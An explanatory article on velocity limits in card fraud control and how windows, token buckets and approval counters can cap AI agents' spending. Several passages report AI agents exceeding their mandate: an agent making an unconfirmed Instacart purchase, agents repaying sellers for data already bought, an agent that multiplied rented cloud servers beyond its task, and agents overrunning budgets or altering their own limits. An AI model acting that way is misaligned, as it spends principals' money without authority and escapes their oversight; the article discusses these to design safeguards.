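# Velocity limits in payment fraud control as a model for limiting AI agents

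## How payments are approved and why their pace is limited

A velocity limit is a cap on the number or total value of transactions within a time window, or since a set event such as the cardholder's last PIN entry. Banks and card companies use these caps on card purchases, cash withdrawals and transfers to limit the damage a stolen card or a mistake can do before anyone notices. A new card might allow $500 of spending a day, or five purchases of any size. Since about 2025, technology companies have also been giving AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a person's behalf) the ability to pay for things, often with the same kind of cap. In both cases, payments can go through much faster than the person who bears the cost reviews them.

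### From the shop to the issuer and back

Visa and Mastercard run four-party networks, as the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a US bank regulator, calls them in its handbook *Merchant Processing* (2014). The parties are the cardholder, the merchant, the merchant's bank (the acquirer) and the bank or firm that provides the card (the issuer). The network, which by custom isn't counted as a party, passes messages between the acquirer and the issuer and writes the rules they follow. American Express and a few other companies each act as both issuer and acquirer.

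Suppose a customer pays $40 for headphones on a shop's website. The shop sends the card details and the amount to its acquirer, or to a processing firm that works for the acquirer. The acquirer puts the request into the card network's format and sends it to the network. The network identifies the issuer from the card number and forwards the request. The issuer approves or declines the payment, and its answer returns to the shop by the same route. This typically takes milliseconds, according to *Card transaction flow*, a guide by Cross River, a US bank that issues cards for other companies' programmes.

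Authorisation is the issuer's decision to approve or decline a payment. The OCC says this step is meant to stop payments with stolen cards and payments by cardholders who have neglected their accounts or gone over their credit limits. The UK's Payment Systems Regulator notes in *What happens when a consumer uses a debit or credit card?* that the issuer may also ask for further proof of identity before it decides. The decision is made too quickly for anyone at the issuer to read the request, so software compares it with a set of rules.

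When the issuer approves a payment, it places a hold on the customer's funds. The merchant is paid later, after it submits the sale for clearing (final details go to the issuer) and settlement (the issuer pays). If the customer disputes the charge, the issuer can start a chargeback, which takes the money back from the merchant. If the merchant has gone bankrupt, its acquirer must cover the loss. The OCC warns that chargebacks from one fraudulent merchant can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars a day. Authorisation is the last point at which refusing a payment avoids both the dispute and the loss.

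The issuer also checks velocity limits when deciding whether to approve a payment. Cross River's *Velocity controls* describes software that first applies the authorisation controls on the account and the card, such as a ban on certain kinds of shop, and then the velocity limits on both. The payment must pass every check, and the software adds it to the running total only if it does. If a card has a $500 daily limit and $470 has already been spent, the software refuses a $40 payment for headphones, however much money the account holds.

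Card networks can run such checks as well as issuers. Mastercard can apply a business customer's rules to the authorisation data on its own network, and then approve, decline or send an alert, as Mastercard's *Spend Controls* describes. FedNow, the US central bank's instant-payment service, also lets banks set thresholds on value and transaction velocity for different groups of customers. The Federal Reserve's *FedNow® Service launches new risk mitigation features and $1 million transaction limit* announced that feature together with an increase in the maximum single payment from $500,000 to $1 million. A higher cap on single payments is compatible with tighter limits on their pace, because the two caps restrict different things.

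### What a velocity limit measures

*Velocity Limits*, a manual by the European payment processor Worldline, defines a velocity limit as a cap on the total amount, the number of transactions, or both, in a given period. *Controlling spending*, by Marqeta, whose software runs card programmes, divides the limit into an amount limit, a usage limit (the number of transactions) and a time window. Some windows restart at midnight, while others always cover the latest 24 hours. An operator can also restrict the limit to one kind of payment or merchant, for example $100 a week at grocery stores.

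A stolen card shows how a velocity limit differs from other controls. Suppose a thief has the card's number, expiry date and security code. The card has a zero balance, a credit limit of $5,000, a per-transaction limit of $200 and a velocity limit of $500 a day. The thief starts buying $150 gift cards online, one after another.

The per-transaction limit caps the size of each transaction, so every $150 purchase passes no matter how many came before it. The credit limit caps what the cardholder may owe at any one time. It stops the thief after 33 purchases totaling $4,950, whether they take a month or an afternoon.

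An identity check tests whether the person paying is the cardholder. Comparing the security code with the issuer's record is one such check, and this thief passes it. A stronger check might stop the thief. Stripe's *Issuing authorization rules* describes how a business can decline a suspicious payment and text the cardholder, who can retry after confirming that the purchase was theirs. But an identity check doesn't limit how many payments the cardholder, or the cardholder's software, can make.

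A fraud score estimates how suspicious a payment looks. Adyen, which processes payments for merchants, raises the score when the billing address does not match the one on the issuer's file, or when one email address appears on too many payments in a given time. Adyen's *Standard risk rules* calls the second kind of rule a velocity rule. The count of recent payments is then one piece of evidence among several, and the payment may still go through. Under a velocity limit, a count or total above the limit is enough to stop the payment.

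The velocity limit on this card allows the thief to buy three gift cards, for $450, and blocks the fourth. It restricts how much the thief can buy before someone checks whether the purchases are honest or sensible, which the limit itself does not do. If nobody checks, the thief can buy another $450 worth the next day.

The industry sometimes counts a cap on single transactions as a velocity limit. Both Marqeta and Highnote's *Velocity Controls*, the manual of another card-issuing platform, list "per transaction" among the time windows for a velocity control. But a limit that applies to one transaction at a time keeps no running total, so it cannot slow spending down. Stripe, a payments company that also issues cards for businesses, applies both kinds of limit by default, according to its *Issuing spending controls*. A new card has a limit of $500 a day if the business sets none, and each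 authorisation is separately capped at $10,000. Twenty charges of $9,000, totalling $180,000, would all fall within the cap on each authorisation, but the daily limit would block every one of them.

Issuers use velocity limits for budgeting as well as fraud control. Cross River lists spending control and budget management as the primary purpose and capping fraud losses as secondary. Highnote mentions both uses. Visa promises banks that its cardholder controls will reduce unauthorised transactions and let customers manage their spending in the moment.

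The same counter can control spending or limit fraud, but the sensible number may differ. One of Cross River's examples is a teenager's debit card with a limit of $50 a day and three purchases. That limit is based on what a teenager ought to spend, whereas a fraud limit starts from what the issuer or cardholder can afford to lose and has to leave room for the customer's ordinary shopping. The teenager's card is arguably the closer precedent for AI agents, because the parent knows who is spending and doubts only the spender's judgement.

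### Repetition and late discovery

A first approved payment shows a thief that the card is live and that the shop accepts it, so the obvious next move is to do the same again. Adyen bases several of its rules on this habit, because fraudsters often make consecutive attempts from the same internet address and reuse email addresses to save the time of creating new ones. Capital One's *What is credit card fraud & how do you report it?* lists small charges among the warning signs, because criminals sometimes use them to avoid detection. Cross River recommends limiting small charges by capping their number, since a per-transaction limit does not stop them.

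A faulty program repeats a payment because whatever triggered the first one is still there. If the program fails to record that it has paid a bill, the bill still looks unpaid, and the program pays it again. AI agents are prone to a similar error. *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026) gave agents wallets and had them deal with some dishonest sellers. In 108 encounters, a seller asked an agent to pay again for data it had already bought, and the agent paid in 52 of them.

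Meanwhile, the cardholder usually doesn't know about the fraud. According to Think Bank's *Reporting fraud*, people often discover it from unfamiliar charges on a statement or when the issuer's fraud department contacts them. Statements typically come monthly, and the OCC notes that US rules give credit card customers 60 days from receiving a statement to report a dispute. A false charge made at the start of a billing month can therefore go unreported for about three months and still be disputed in time. A phone alert can cut the delay to minutes if the cardholder reads it.

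The damage therefore depends on how fast payments go through and how long it takes before someone checks the account. Alerts and frequent statements can shorten that delay, while a velocity limit restricts the pace of payments even if no one reads the alerts.

### Purchases by AI delegates

An AI delegate is an AI agent with authority to buy, pay or make commitments for a person or organisation, called the principal. The mandate records what the delegate may do, within what limits and until when. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, for example, the user signs mandates cryptographically so that others can verify them. Ed McLaughlin, the president of Mastercard, told the Fortune editor Ruth Umoh that the essentials of a mandate are which agent is buying, who permitted it, and what it may buy. He also wants to bring people "back into the loop" so that they can refuse (Umoh, 2026, *What if a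 rogue AI agent goes on a spending spree?*).

Expiry matters because an authorisation can remain valid after the user's wishes change. Fortune (2026) describes an agent with a standing authorisation that its user approved weeks earlier. Today the user tells it to search but not to buy. The retailer sees only that the authorisation is still valid, so it completes the sale if the agent tries to buy.

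A person who clicks "Buy" in an ordinary online purchase confirms their identity and their intention at once. *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (2025) points out that a delegate's purchase lacks this confirmation. People are also slow, which limits the pace of their purchases without anyone having to design a limit, and a delegate's purchases lack this too. O'Brien and Phelps (2026) found in *2026 Findings from the Diary of Consumer Payment Choice* that the average US consumer made 47 payments a month in 2025, of which 31, or about one a day, were by credit or debit card.

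Suppose a shopper makes three $10 purchases a day and checks her card app every evening. At worst she finds three bad purchases totaling $30, and she will probably remember making them. If a delegate instead makes a $10 purchase every minute for eight hours, by that evening it has made 480 purchases and spent $4,800. The review interval, meaning the longest time that passes before the principal or someone acting for them examines what was done, is one day in both cases. A limit of $500 a day would stop the delegate after fifty purchases. All fifty may be mistakes, but the delegate will have spent $4,300 less, and the shopper will have a list short enough to read.

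Reviewing every payment as it happens is often unrealistic. AI agents buy data and computing services in tiny amounts, and Srivastava and Paul (2026), in *Agentic Commerce Bench*, measured a median payment of $0.007. One human review costs about a dollar, or 143 times that payment. Some of these payments use stablecoins, which are digital tokens that hold a fixed value against a currency such as the dollar. *Compliance-Aware Agentic Payments on Stablecoin Rails* (2026) argues that safeguards for such payments must stay effective when people are not continuously involved. A late review is less useful on these systems because a settled transfer stays in place even if the agent later corrects its work.

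In early 2025 the Washington Post journalist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, an agent from OpenAI, to look for cheap eggs. He had given it his logins for grocery delivery services, which had his credit cards on file, and he walked away from the computer. Fowler recounts that a few minutes later he got an alert from his card app about a purchase on Instacart. The order came to $31.43, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028*, and OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguard, a required confirmation before any purchase, had failed. Few people would set a daily limit low enough to block that order, but a limit could have restricted how many more orders went through before Fowler picked up his phone.

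Companies now offer principals both approvals and spending limits. When Stripe opened its Link wallet to agents in April 2026, a person had to review each spending request before the agent received the means to pay. Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay* also announced plans to let people set spending limits and choose when an agent may act without further approval. Stripe's *Issuing for agents* already provides businesses with cards that have limits per transaction or over a rolling period. A principal who moves from approvals to limits saves a lot of time but loses the chance to stop a bad purchase that is within budget. Umoh gives the example of an agent that books a nonrefundable flight for the wrong date.

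## Counting payments over time and calculating the possible loss

A principal who replaces approvals with a spending limit needs to know how much can be lost before the next review. That depends on how the limit counts time as well as on its size. If two issuers both set a limit of $500 a day but measure the day differently, a thief with one evening can take $500 from one card and $1,000 from the other.

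### How the counter works

Suppose the owner of the card with the $500 daily limit has again spent $470 today, but this time she tries to buy a $30 charger. The issuer's software looks up today's total, adds $30 and compares the result, $500, with the limit. Because the result doesn't exceed the limit, the software approves the payment and stores $500 as the new total. If the charger had cost $31, the software would have declined the payment, but she could still have bought something for $30 or less.

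A system can either allow or decline a payment that brings the total exactly to the cap. The sample rules in Adyen's *Examples of transaction rules* decline a payment only when the total exceeds the cap, so the $30 charger would pass. The software also needs a counter key, which is whatever the limit applies to. Here the key is the card, but it could be an account with several cards.

A control has to compare the possible loss with the limit before it allows a payment. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulated fifty purchasing agents whose owner could tolerate a loss of $250,000. One control halted all the agents once observed losses reached that amount. The final loss was 1.03 times the tolerance when the control received loss data instantly, and 2.2 times when the data arrived fifty time steps late. A control that checked a shared budget before each purchase kept the loss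 within the tolerance in all 300 runs.

The software must update its totals when an approved payment later changes. According to Adyen's *Use transaction rules*, a payment counts once the issuer authorises it, whether or not the merchant has collected the money. If the authorisation expires or the merchant cancels it in full, Adyen subtracts the payment from both the total amount and the number of payments. A refund reduces only the total amount, so a customer limited to five purchases who returns one can still make only four others.

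Lithic, another company whose software runs card programmes, treats refunds more strictly. Lithic's *Spend Limits* gives the example of a card with a limit of $1,000 a month. The customer buys something for $900 on day 1 and gets a full refund on day 5. On day 10 she tries to spend another $900. Lithic declines it because only $100 of the allowance is left, even though the refund brought her net spending back to zero. Lithic explains that these limits control how fast a customer spends, which a refund doesn't change.

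### Calendar windows and rolling windows

A calendar window restarts at a fixed time. Stripe restarts its daily limits at midnight UTC, which is 7 p.m. in New York in winter. Lithic's *Velocity Limit Rules* sets the restart at midnight in New York. Adyen lets the business choose when the window restarts. One of its sample rules caps an account at €1,000 a day and restarts at midnight in Amsterdam. Another allows 50 payments a month and restarts on the 15th.

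This kind of counter is easy to build because the software stores only a running total and the time the window began. But the total returns to zero at each restart, so a thief who steals a card in New York at 6:50 p.m. in winter can spend $500 before Stripe's daily limit restarts at 7 p.m. and another $500 just afterwards. *Designing Scalable Rate Limiting Systems* (Guan, 2026) describes the same problem in software that limits requests to websites, where a burst of requests spanning the restart can reach double the limit.

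A rolling window always covers the most recent stretch of time, so it has no restart for a thief to exploit. Each time a payment arrives, the software discards payments that are too old and adds up the rest. If the thief spends $500 at 6:50 p.m., he can't spend any more until 6:50 the next evening.

Rolling windows take more memory than calendar windows because the software has to store the time of each payment. For a million users with up to 100 requests each, Guan calculates 800 megabytes for rolling windows and 16 megabytes for calendar windows, and a bank can afford either.

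Issuers already offer rolling windows of many lengths. Lithic accepts windows from ten seconds to 31 days, and one of Adyen's sample rules allows €2,000 in the last 12 hours. The names of these limits can mislead. Adyen uses "rolling" for a window that restarts on a schedule and calls a true rolling window "sliding". Lithic's monthly spend limit looks back only about 25 days because Lithic subtracts a six-day margin from the calendar month.

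Some settings mix the two designs. Highnote's *Configure Velocity Controls* describes a 90-day window that moves forward one UTC day at a time, so a whole day's payments drop out of the total at midnight. It also describes cooldowns, which can make a cardholder wait a minute or an hour between payments. A one-hour cooldown after every payment is equivalent to a one-hour rolling window with a cap of one payment.

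### The token bucket

A token bucket is an allowance that refills steadily instead of restarting. Engineers use it mainly to control network traffic and requests to web services, and Guan names Amazon and Stripe among the companies that do so. For payments, a bucket could hold at most b dollars and gain r dollars an hour. Each purchase would remove its price, and the software would decline any purchase that costs more than the amount left. A full bucket gains nothing more, so a month with few purchases doesn't build up a huge allowance.

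For example, a bucket might hold up to $60 and gain $30 an hour. It is full at noon, when a delegate buys a $60 headset and empties it. At 12:30 it holds $15, so the software declines a $20 payment for a cable. At 12:40 it holds $20, and the delegate buys the cable, which empties the bucket again. If the delegate buys nothing else for two hours, the bucket is full at 2:40.

The software stores the amount in the bucket and the time of the last update, so it doesn't need to add money every second. When a payment arrives, it multiplies the time since that update by r, adds the result to the stored amount, and caps the total at b. This takes no more memory than a calendar window.

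The designer has to decide what happens when the bucket holds some money but not enough for a purchase. *Diffserv Informal Management Model* (Bernet, 2002), a guide to managing internet traffic, describes a strict bucket, which rejects the whole packet of data, and a loose bucket, which accepts the packet and lets the balance fall below zero. A loose bucket would be a poor choice for money because, with $1 left, it would approve a $5,000 purchase unless another control blocked it. A strict bucket never approves a purchase larger than its capacity, b, so b also acts as a per-transaction limit.

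*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) applies a token bucket to the extra permissions that an AI agent requests during a task. Each earlier request, including a refused one, increases the number of tokens the next one takes from the bucket, and this increase fades with time. An agent stuck in a loop therefore empties its bucket sooner than one that spreads the same number of requests over a day. A payment limit could use the same method to restrict a faulty program that keeps paying the same bill.

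### The largest possible loss

The worst-case loss under a calendar or rolling window depends on the cap C, the window length W, and the time to detection D. D runs from the first bad payment until someone stops the payments, so it includes any delay between noticing the problem and blocking the card. In the worst case, every payment during D is bad, and whoever is making the payments spends the allowance as soon as it becomes available.

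For a rolling window, cut the time D into stretches of length W, with a shorter one at the end if necessary. No stretch can contain more than C of spending, because a single window covers it. The number of stretches is D/W rounded up, which mathematicians write as ⌈D/W⌉. So:

Largest loss with a rolling window = C × ⌈D/W⌉

A thief causes the largest possible loss by spending the full limit C at once, waiting for the time window W to pass, and spending C again. If C is $500, W is 24 hours, and the time to detection D is 36 hours, then D/W is 1.5, which rounds up to 2, so the loss can reach $1,000.

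With a calendar window, the same 36 hours can touch three days. If the theft begins at 11 p.m. on Monday, it ends at 11 a.m. on Wednesday, and the thief gets the full allowance for Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. A calendar window can therefore allow one C more:

Largest loss with a calendar window = C × (⌈D/W⌉ + 1)

A token bucket starts with at most b dollars and gains at most rD dollars before detection. A strict bucket cannot pay out more than it has held, so:

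Largest loss with a token bucket = b + rD

*Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a chapter of a university textbook on networks, proves this bound by tracking the bucket's contents plus everything sent, minus the refill so far. While the bucket is filling, this total stays equal to the bucket's capacity, because each packet lowers the contents by as much as it raises the amount sent. The contents can't be negative, so the amount sent can't exceed the capacity plus the refill. A loose bucket could exceed the bound by nearly the price of one purchase.

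The table compares the largest losses for a limit of $500 a day. The bucket holds $500 and regains $500 over 24 hours.

| Time to detection | Rolling window | Token bucket | Calendar window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $500 | $521 | $1,000 |
| 24 hours | $500 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 36 hours | $1,000 | $1,250 | $1,500 |
| 3 days | $1,500 | $2,000 | $2,000 |

With a rolling daily window, the largest loss is $500 whether detection takes an hour or a full day. Faster detection still helps against a thief who has to walk from shop to shop, but software can spend the whole allowance before an alert reaches anyone. *AESP* (Wang, 2026), which proposes a payment protocol for AI agents, acknowledges that its own limits cap the total but still let a compromised agent spend the rest of the day's budget within seconds.

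When a theft takes weeks to detect, the loss can keep growing under a daily limit. Lithic's default limits for an account are $1,250 a day and $5,000 a month. If the account holder discovers a theft only after 30 days, the daily limit alone would allow a loss of $37,500. The monthly limit reduces this to $10,000 (two monthly allowances, because Lithic's month is about 25 days). After 90 days, the loss could reach $112,500 with only the daily limit and $20,000 with the monthly limit as well. According to Mohammadi, short windows restrict bursts, but restricting campaigns requires longer ones. Wang combines limits over a rolling 24 hours, a rolling week and a calendar month.

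A limit on the number of payments bounds the loss only if there is also a limit on their size. Adyen's sample rule of 50 payments a month would allow 50 payments of any size. If each payment is also limited to $200, C in the formulas becomes 50 × $200, or $10,000.

### The prepaid card thefts of 2012 and 2013

In December 2012 and February 2013, criminals stole about $45 million from cash machines using a handful of prepaid card accounts. Hackers first broke into the companies that processed the cards' payments. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York, in *Eight Members Of New York Cell Of Cybercrime Organization Indicted*, they raised the accounts' balances and in effect removed the withdrawal limits. The loss on a prepaid card is normally limited to the money loaded onto it, but raising the balances removed that limit too.

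They then sent the card numbers and PINs to crews around the world, who copied the data onto the magnetic strips of other cards, such as gift cards. The hackers kept their access to the processors' networks and watched the withdrawals as the crews made them.

The December theft used five accounts at RAKBANK, a bank in the United Arab Emirates, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *How do you get $45 million from ATMs?*. The crews made more than 4,500 withdrawals in about 20 countries and took about $5 million. The New York crew made about 750 of these withdrawals, at more than 140 machines, in two hours and 25 minutes.

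The second theft, from Bank Muscat in Oman, was eight times as large. *Members Of New York Cell Of Cybercrime Organization Plead Guilty* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York) reports about 36,000 withdrawals in 24 countries, worth about $40 million, over approximately 10 hours, or about one withdrawal per second. Bank Muscat (2013) said in a notice to investors that 12 prepaid travel cards were involved, so the crews took an average of about $3.3 million per card.

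Suppose, for illustration, that each of the 12 accounts had kept a daily cap of $1,000. With a rolling day, D is 10 hours and W is 24, so ⌈D/W⌉ is 1 and the crews could have taken at most $12,000 in total. With a calendar day, they could have taken up to $24,000, because the cap would have reset at midnight, during the theft.

The effect of a calendar-day limit would have depended on which time zone the processor used. The New York crew worked from 3 p.m. on February 19 until 1:26 a.m. on February 20. A counter that reset at midnight in New York, or at midnight UTC, would have given the thieves a second allowance partway through. But 3 p.m. in New York is midnight in Oman, so if no crew started earlier, a counter on Omani time would have treated the whole theft as one day, and the calendar limit would also have held the loss to $12,000.

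Both figures are tiny beside $40 million, so having a cap that stays in place matters far more than the choice between a rolling and a calendar window. The organiser, Ercan Findikoglu, had used the same method in 2011 to steal about $10 million. A US court sentenced him in 2017 to eight years in prison and ordered him to repay about $55 million, as the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York, reported in *Leader Of Three Worldwide Cyberattacks Sentenced To 8 Years*.

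### Choosing a cap from the review interval

A principal can use the formula in reverse to set the cap from the loss she can tolerate. Suppose she reviews her AI delegate's purchases every 8 hours and can accept losing $300 between reviews. For the moment, assume she stops any bad payments as soon as she reviews them, so D is at most 8 hours. The cap should then be $300 divided by ⌈D/W⌉.

If she chooses a rolling window of one hour, eight windows fit between reviews, so the cap must be $37.50. With an 8-hour window, only one fits, and the cap can be $300. The largest loss is $300 in both cases, but the hourly cap would block the delegate from buying a $60 printer cartridge even if the delegate had spent nothing all week, while the 8-hour cap would permit it.

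A window longer than the review interval also restricts legitimate spending without lowering the worst-case loss. With a cap of $300 over a rolling 24 hours, the delegate can still lose $300 between two reviews, and its legitimate purchases have to fit within $300 a day. The 8-hour window allows up to $900 a day, in three portions that the principal reviews separately. So for a given tolerable loss, a window that matches the review interval leaves the most room for legitimate purchases.

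The window should be a little longer than the time between reviews. Suppose the principal takes 20 minutes to read the list and block the delegate. D is now 8 hours and 20 minutes, slightly more than one 8-hour window, and the largest loss rises from $300 to $600, because a delegate that spent its allowance right after the last review could spend it again while she was reading. A rolling 9-hour window with the same cap brings the largest loss back to $300, and Lithic's software would accept it as a setting of 32,400 seconds.

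A shorter window does reduce the possible loss when someone notices a problem early. If the principal checks after an hour, the hourly cap has limited the loss to $37.50, whereas the delegate may already have spent all $300 under the 8-hour cap. A token bucket is a compromise. A bucket that holds $60 and refills at $30 an hour also allows at most $300 in 8 hours ($60 + 8 × $30), and it permits the $60 cartridge when full. The largest loss after one hour is $90, and the 20-minute delay adds only $10.

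Calendar windows need a smaller cap unless they restart exactly when the reviews happen. If the count restarts at 8 a.m. and the principal reviews and settles everything at exactly that time, a $300 cap is safe. If she does this at 8:10 instead, the delegate could have spent $300 just before the restart and another $300 just after it. The cap would then have to be $150, because two 8-hour calendar windows can overlap the time between one review and the next.

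If the principal misses a review, D grows to 16 hours, and the 8-hour cap allows a loss of $600. A second cap of, say, $450 over a rolling 24 hours would limit the loss to that amount, but it would also refuse some legitimate payments on a busy day.

### When losses can exceed the formulas

The formulas rest on three assumptions: the counter is correct, attackers cannot change the cap, and all spending passes through the counter. Each assumption can fail in an ordinary payment system.

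Stripe warns that its software may take up to 30 seconds to add a payment to the total. This delay hardly matters for a person who takes a minute over each purchase, but a faulty AI agent making ten $20 purchases a second could spend about $6,000 over its cap before the total was updated. Highnote says the results of its controls can lag by up to 15 seconds, and Lithic says spending can exceed its limits in some cases. A correct total can also become too low when a restaurant later adds a tip or a hotel adds a fee.

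Even a fast counter can fail if two payments arrive together. Suppose $100 of the allowance remains and the delegate submits two $80 purchases at the same moment. If the software reads the total for both purchases before updating it for either, it approves both. A reservation, which sets money aside against a limit before a payment completes, prevents this. Wang has the software check the limit and reserve the money in one step, with no other request in between. Once the software has signed a payment and released it to the agent, it keeps the reservation even if the payment has not gone through, because the agent could still submit it.

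Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, compared two budget counters in a program that handed out work to several AI agents at once. The agents exceeded the budget in all 30 runs with an unprotected counter, and in none of the 30 runs with a locked counter, which makes each request wait its turn.

The Bank Muscat hackers changed the cap, which was assumed to stay fixed. An AI delegate with access to its own settings might do the same, by accident or because an attacker has taken control of it. Wang's design stores the limits and counters where the agent cannot write to them, and the principal must confirm any increase in the limits with a fingerprint or face scan. Wang acknowledges that this protection fails if the agent can reach the payment-signing software without going through the limit check. Resetting the count has much the same effect as raising the cap. At Highnote, detaching a velocity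 control from a card and reattaching it clears the total, so anyone with permission to do this can renew the card's allowance.

Spending can also bypass the counter. A merchant sometimes sends a charge for settlement without first asking for authorisation, and Lithic's limits cannot block such a charge. A limit may also count only certain payments. Lithic's example limit of $400 a day in cash withdrawals does not count purchases made with the card.

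Services that bill after use are particularly risky for AI agents. In May 2026, an operator gave an agent full access to an Amazon cloud computing account and asked it to scan a hobbyists' network. InfoQ (2026) reports that the agent rented five large servers and then repeatedly duplicated the whole set-up. The operator noticed a day later, when Amazon charged the card $6,531.30. Amazon eventually reduced the bill to $1,894.

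A daily limit on that card would have had no charges to count while the agent was renting servers. It could have declined the charge at the end, but the operator would still have owed Amazon the money. Khan collected 63 reports of AI agents overrunning their budgets between 2023 and 2026, and describes how a loop that costs a few cents per attempt can run up thousands of dollars before the operator notices. To contain such costs, the counter has to check each order the agent places with the service before the service starts charging for it.

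## Limits that require fresh approval after a run of payments

Calendar windows, rolling windows and token buckets all renew an allowance as time passes, whether or not anyone has looked at the account. If a principal goes away for ten days and leaves a delegate with a cap of $600 per rolling 24 hours, she could come back to a loss of $6,000. Another kind of velocity limit stops a card or delegate after a certain number or value of payments, and renews the allowance only when someone with authority gives fresh approval.

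### Chip cards that pay without contacting the issuer

A chip card and a payment terminal can approve a small purchase without contacting the issuer, for example on a plane or in a shop with a broken connection. The card industry calls this an offline payment. In an online payment, the terminal contacts the issuer first, even if the customer is standing at a shop counter. The issuer's velocity limits can't stop an offline payment, because the issuer learns of it only afterwards. A stolen card that stayed offline could keep working long after its owner reported it.

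EMVCo, which the major card networks own jointly, publishes the EMV standard for chip cards. Its *EMV Integrated Circuit Card Specifications for Payment Systems Book 3 Application Specification* (2022) describes velocity checking, a procedure that makes cards contact the issuer from time to time. The issuer stores a lower and an upper limit on the chip. The chip counts its transactions and also stores the count from when it last went online. The terminal subtracts that stored count from the current one to find how many transactions the card has made since then, including the payment in progress.

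Above the lower limit, the terminal should contact the issuer, but the payment can still go through offline if there is no connection. Above the upper limit, the issuer may want the terminal to refuse any payment that can't go online. With limits of 3 and 6, a typical set-up works like this:

| Payments since the last online one | Terminal has a connection | Terminal has no connection |
|---|---|---|
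| 1 to 3 | Approves offline | Approves offline |
| 4 to 6 | Contacts the issuer | Approves offline |
| 7 or more | Contacts the issuer | Refuses |

Suppose the card last went online at transaction 100, and its owner is now shopping on a ferry with no signal. At transaction 103 the difference is 3, which equals but doesn't exceed the lower limit. At 104 the terminal tries to reach the issuer, fails, and approves the payment. It does the same at 105 and 106, then declines the payment at 107. If the ferry had docked before transaction 105 and the issuer had approved that payment, the card would have stored 105 as its last online transaction and begun a new run of offline payments.

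The card restarts the count only after it verifies that the reply came from its issuer, a check called issuer authentication. A thief therefore can't restart the count with a terminal that simulates going online.

If the chip fails to return either count, the terminal records that the card has exceeded both limits. It does the same if the current count is not higher than the saved one, which should never happen on a working card. A thief therefore can't get around the limits by wiping the counter. But if either limit is missing, the terminal skips the velocity check altogether.

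Exceeding a limit only sets a flag. The issuer decides what each flag does by storing three lists on the chip: flags that make the terminal refuse a payment outright, flags that make it contact the issuer, and flags that make it refuse if it can't make contact. If the issuer leaves out the third list, any flag makes the terminal refuse a payment when it can't connect. A card with limits of 3 and 6 would then stop working on the ferry at the fourth payment instead of the seventh, so the issuer has to deliberately allow the three extra payments.

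This design limits the loss without any reference to time. If the terminal also refuses offline payments of $50 or more, a thief can make at most six, worth less than $300 in total, however long the owner takes to notice the theft. But if nobody has reported the card and the issuer approves an online payment, the thief can make up to six more offline payments.

Terminals can also choose payments at random to send online, so a thief can't be sure that even the first one will stay offline. Below a threshold, every payment has the same chance of selection. Between the threshold and the floor limit (the amount at which payments should always go online), the chance rises in a straight line:

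Chance of selection = T + (M − T) × (amount − threshold) / (floor limit − threshold)

T is the basic percentage and M is the maximum. Suppose T is 10%, M is 50%, the threshold is $20 and the floor limit is $100. A $15 purchase then has a 10% chance of going online, and a $60 purchase has a 30% chance. EMVCo has a separate check for customers who split one large sale into small ones.

### Contactless payments in the European Union

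When a customer taps a card, the check that restarts the count usually verifies who is paying. EU law generally requires strong customer authentication for electronic payments, meaning proof from at least two of three categories: something the payer knows (such as a PIN), something she has (such as the card) and something she is (such as a fingerprint). *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) lets providers skip this for a contactless payment of up to €50 if, since the last strong authentication, the customer has either spent no more than €150 by contactless or made no more than five contactless payments in a row. For small online purchases, the corresponding limits are €30, €100 and five payments.

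A bank asked the European Banking Authority (EBA) whether it could choose between the €150 test and the five-payment test. The EBA answered in *Contactless payments at point of sale* that a provider applies one of the two, not both. Choosing at the outset would be preferable, but the EBA also allows a provider to decide payment by payment.

The choice of test affects honest customers and thieves differently. Someone who buys ten €4 coffees never needs a PIN under the €150 test, but needs one for the sixth coffee under the five-payment test. A thief who spends €50 at a time can take €250 under the five-payment test, and €150 or €200 under the €150 test, depending on whether the provider counts the current payment. Under the regulation's wording, only previous payments count, so a thief who had spent exactly €150 could make one more purchase.

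The financial company Vivid counts the current payment toward its contactless limit. Vivid's *What are the limits for contactless payments?* describes a customer who makes seven €20 payments in January and tries to make an eighth in February. Vivid declines the eighth because it would bring the total to €160. The total does not reset at the start of a new month, only when the customer makes a payment or cash withdrawal with the PIN. Counting the current payment is stricter than the regulation requires, but the EBA permits it.

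According to the EBA's *Contactless transactions*, providers need only count payments they have executed, though they may count every payment they have authorised. Counting only executed payments keeps a failed purchase from using up a customer's limit. This would be risky with an AI delegate, which could submit dozens of payments before the provider had executed the first. Reserving part of the limit for each payment when it is submitted avoids this problem.

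Another EBA answer, *Contactless payments at point of sale*, requires strong authentication at a shop or cash machine to restart the count. An authenticated internet purchase doesn't restart it. *Applicability of the low-value contactless exemption to contactless-only devices* covers payment stickers and simple smartwatches, which can't take a PIN. The customer may authenticate on her phone, but only as part of a payment with the sticker or watch itself. The EBA explains that the limits are meant to stop someone from using a lost or stolen device indefinitely. If approving a purchase on her laptop restarted the count on a card she had lost, the cardholder would unknowingly allow a thief to make another run of payments.

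These rules may change because a new EU Payment Services Regulation will govern strong authentication. PwC (2026) expects most of the accompanying technical standards within 12 to 18 months after the regulation enters into force.

### The end of fixed contactless limits in the UK

The UK used to have the same kind of rule, with limits of £100 for one payment and either £300 in total or five payments since the last strong authentication. The UK regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), abolished these limits on 19 March 2026. Under the FCA's *Technical Standards (Strong Customer Authentication and Common and Secure Methods of Communication)* (2025), a firm may skip strong authentication for any contactless payment it identifies as low risk, as long as it monitors transactions for fraud.

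The FCA's *Handbook Notice No 136* (2025) says the change followed a letter from the Prime Minister asking regulators to support economic growth. Firms can now adjust their limits for inflation, new technology and changes in how people shop. The FCA argues that firms have a financial reason to be careful, because they must still refund customers for unauthorised payments. Of the members of the public who responded to its consultation, 84% opposed the change, many of them worried about fraud. The FCA replied that it expected most firms to keep their existing limits for now, and promised to act if fraud rose. Neither supporters nor opponents backed their predictions with data, and the FCA did not quantify the costs or benefits.

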